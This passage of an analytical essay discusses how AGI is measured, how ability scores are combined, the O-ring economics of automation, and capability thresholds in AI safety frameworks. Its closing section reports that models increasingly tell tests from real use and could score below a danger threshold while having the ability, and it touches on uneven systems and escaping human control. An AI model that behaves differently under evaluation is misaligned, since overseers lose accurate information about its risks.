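| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the 57% is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The zero for storage means that neither model could learn something in one conversation and still recall it weeks later. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

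### What an average does with a zero

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on storage still gets nine points from the two abilities combined, and asks whether a system that retains nothing new can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total could mislead, because a system with 90% overall and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

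Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes other ways of combining the scores. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, the generalised mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches −∞ it approaches the lowest score. The table applies these means to GPT-5's scores and to those of an imaginary successor that differs only in scoring 30% on storage.

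| Method | GPT-5 | With storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

The same improvement in one ability adds three points by the first method and 54 by the second. So whether general intelligence appears to grow gradually or arrive suddenly can depend on the formula, even when everyone agrees on the ten scores.

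A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks and reports 16% for GPT-5. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24%. He argues that this is more realistic than the ordinary average because it is closer to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the agreement depends on the choice of benchmark, and leading models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

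*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) rules out compensation more directly by requiring a minimum on every ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, treat intelligence as continuous and compare a system with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties. But the profiles they pick out include a system above the human median on all ten and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. Both standards are demanding. If human scores on the ten faculties follow a normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all of them. A system could fail the easier standard and still have more even abilities than most people.

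An average score can hide large differences between abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested models on parts of a standard intelligence test. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. Averaging a 98th-percentile score and a 1st-percentile score in standard deviations gives a result near the 45th percentile, which is about average for an adult.

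In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe generality as a "general intelligence floor" from which stronger abilities rise as spikes. The floor determines a system's level of AGI, and the jaggedness index measures the unevenness above and below it. They suspect that a model with a very low floor will have little effect on society however good it is at mathematics, because most useful work also needs some memory and planning. But they think a very uneven system could transform some industries before its floor reaches AGI.

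The floor has to refer to broad abilities or to most tasks, not to the worst result on any single task. If the tasks are narrow enough, every model has a picture it always misreads and every person has something they can't do, so everyone's floor would be zero. Even with the broader definition, the floor still depends on how finely abilities or tasks are divided.

### A milestone without a date

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that it doesn't much matter where the threshold for AGI is set. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was obvious to everyone and had immediate consequences. There is no such test for AGI, and even a very capable system affects the economy only as organisations find uses for it and change how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. A company's announcement that it has built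 AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

In September 2026, OpenAI came close to such an announcement when its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that there wasn't yet enough evidence to call it AGI (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

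Better measurements probably wouldn't have resolved this disagreement. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test. It also reported a score of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. People can accept both scores and still disagree about whether the model qualifies as AGI.

The term "AGI" once had contractual consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The two companies reportedly considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Brockman said at the launch that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the label changes little.

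Their claim that the effects will be slow is more debatable. It is most convincing for hospitals and schools, which have to reorganise before they can use a new system well, and less convincing for AI research, where developers can start using their own new model the same day. A threshold in AI research could therefore matter long before most of the economy had adopted the new systems.

### Jobs that need every part

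Gradual progress in an AI system can also have sudden effects. The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, making a product requires several tasks, and its value is proportional to the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. One badly done task can therefore ruin the whole product, as in Coey's three-task model.

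Suppose a job has ten parts and is worth $100 if all of them are right and nothing otherwise. A person gets each part right 95% of the time, so the expected value is 0.95¹⁰ × $100, or about $60. An AI system gets nine parts right 99% of the time but is worse at the tenth. Keeping a person on the job costs $20, and the AI costs almost nothing.

| AI's success on the tenth part | 30% | 50% | 70% | 75% | 90% |
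|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does everything | $27 | $46 | $64 | $69 | $82 |
| Person does the tenth part, after wages | $67 | $67 | $67 | $67 | $67 |
| Better choice | Person stays | Person stays | Person stays | AI alone | AI alone |

As the AI improves from 30% to 70% on the tenth part, the employer changes nothing. At about 73%, the person has no tasks left. Someone looking only at employment would see no effect and then a complete one, although the system improved smoothly.

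Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply Kremer's model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). They argue that a person who no longer has to do nine of the parts can spend all their time on the tenth and do it better. If this raises the person's success on that part from 95% to 99%, the AI has to reach 77% before it takes over. The person's work also becomes more valuable in the meantime. One extra percentage point of success on the tenth part is worth 63 cents when a person does everything, and 91 cents once the AI does the other nine. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that wages can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts that add up the share of tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

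One objection is that many jobs aren't like this. If someone can check a part and redo it, a failure takes some time to fix but doesn't ruin the product. A report with a weak section is still worth something, and an employer can often move the hard part into a different job. Multiplication suits work where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice, such as the brand case in the consultants' experiment.

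Sudden effects in individual jobs also needn't add up to a sudden effect on the economy. If 1,000 jobs have switching points spread evenly between 50% and 100%, each percentage point of improvement automates 20 of them. For the whole economy to change abruptly, many jobs would have to share a weakest part, and AI would have to overcome it in all of them at about the same time. Long-term memory might be such a part. Physical work might be another, but progress there is far behind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

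Morris and colleagues make a similar prediction based on how even a system's capabilities are. They expect uneven systems mostly to complement people, who can fill the gaps. A system with more even capabilities might have little effect on employment until it becomes cheaper than people for whole jobs, and then replace them quickly. They don't test this hypothesis on employment data.

### Yes-or-no rules for dangerous abilities

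AI developers deliberately use thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The tests behind these frameworks give graded results, but a company must either release a model or hold it back, so it needs a cutoff. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to relax the standard once a model is ready for release.

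Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then has to add safeguards before release. In July 2025 the company applied this level to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer, even though it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached it. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models with extra safeguards that year because testing couldn't rule out that the models could give novices such help.

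A rule that applies when a company can't rule out that a model is over a capability line is much stricter than one that applies only when the company has shown that it is. Suppose the line is a 50% success rate and the test has 40 questions. With the usual 95% margin of error, a model that answers 15 correctly (37.5%) could have a true rate of up to about 52%, so the company can't rule out that it is over the line. Showing that a model is over the line would take at least 26 correct answers. A model with 15 to 25 correct answers therefore counts as over the line under the first rule but not the second.

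An uneven profile makes such rules harder to apply, because a dangerous project may need every step to work. In a hypothetical five-step project, a model might succeed 90% of the time on four steps and 2% on the fifth, while a novice succeeds 20% of the time on those four and 90% on the fifth.

| Who attempts the project | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Novice alone | 0.1% |
| Model alone | 1.3% |
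| Each does the steps they are better at | 59% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may pose less risk of escaping human control, because they depend on people to fill their gaps. That may be true of a system acting by itself, but someone who wants to misuse it will fill the gaps willingly. Such a system could therefore seem nearly harmless when tested alone. To assess the risk of misuse, developers need to test how much a model helps people as well as what it can do alone.

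A change to the software around a model, like the one that helped GPT-6 Astra with the ARC-AGI-3 games, could also remove the one weakness that had kept the model below a danger threshold, without any new training. A company that tested only the original set-up would not notice.

Morris and colleagues add that frameworks mostly look for spikes in particular dangerous skills and should also track the floor. Planning an attack takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rising floor may give earlier warning than any single skill. Nobody has yet shown how much warning it gives. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could score below a threshold in testing despite having the ability the threshold was meant to detect.
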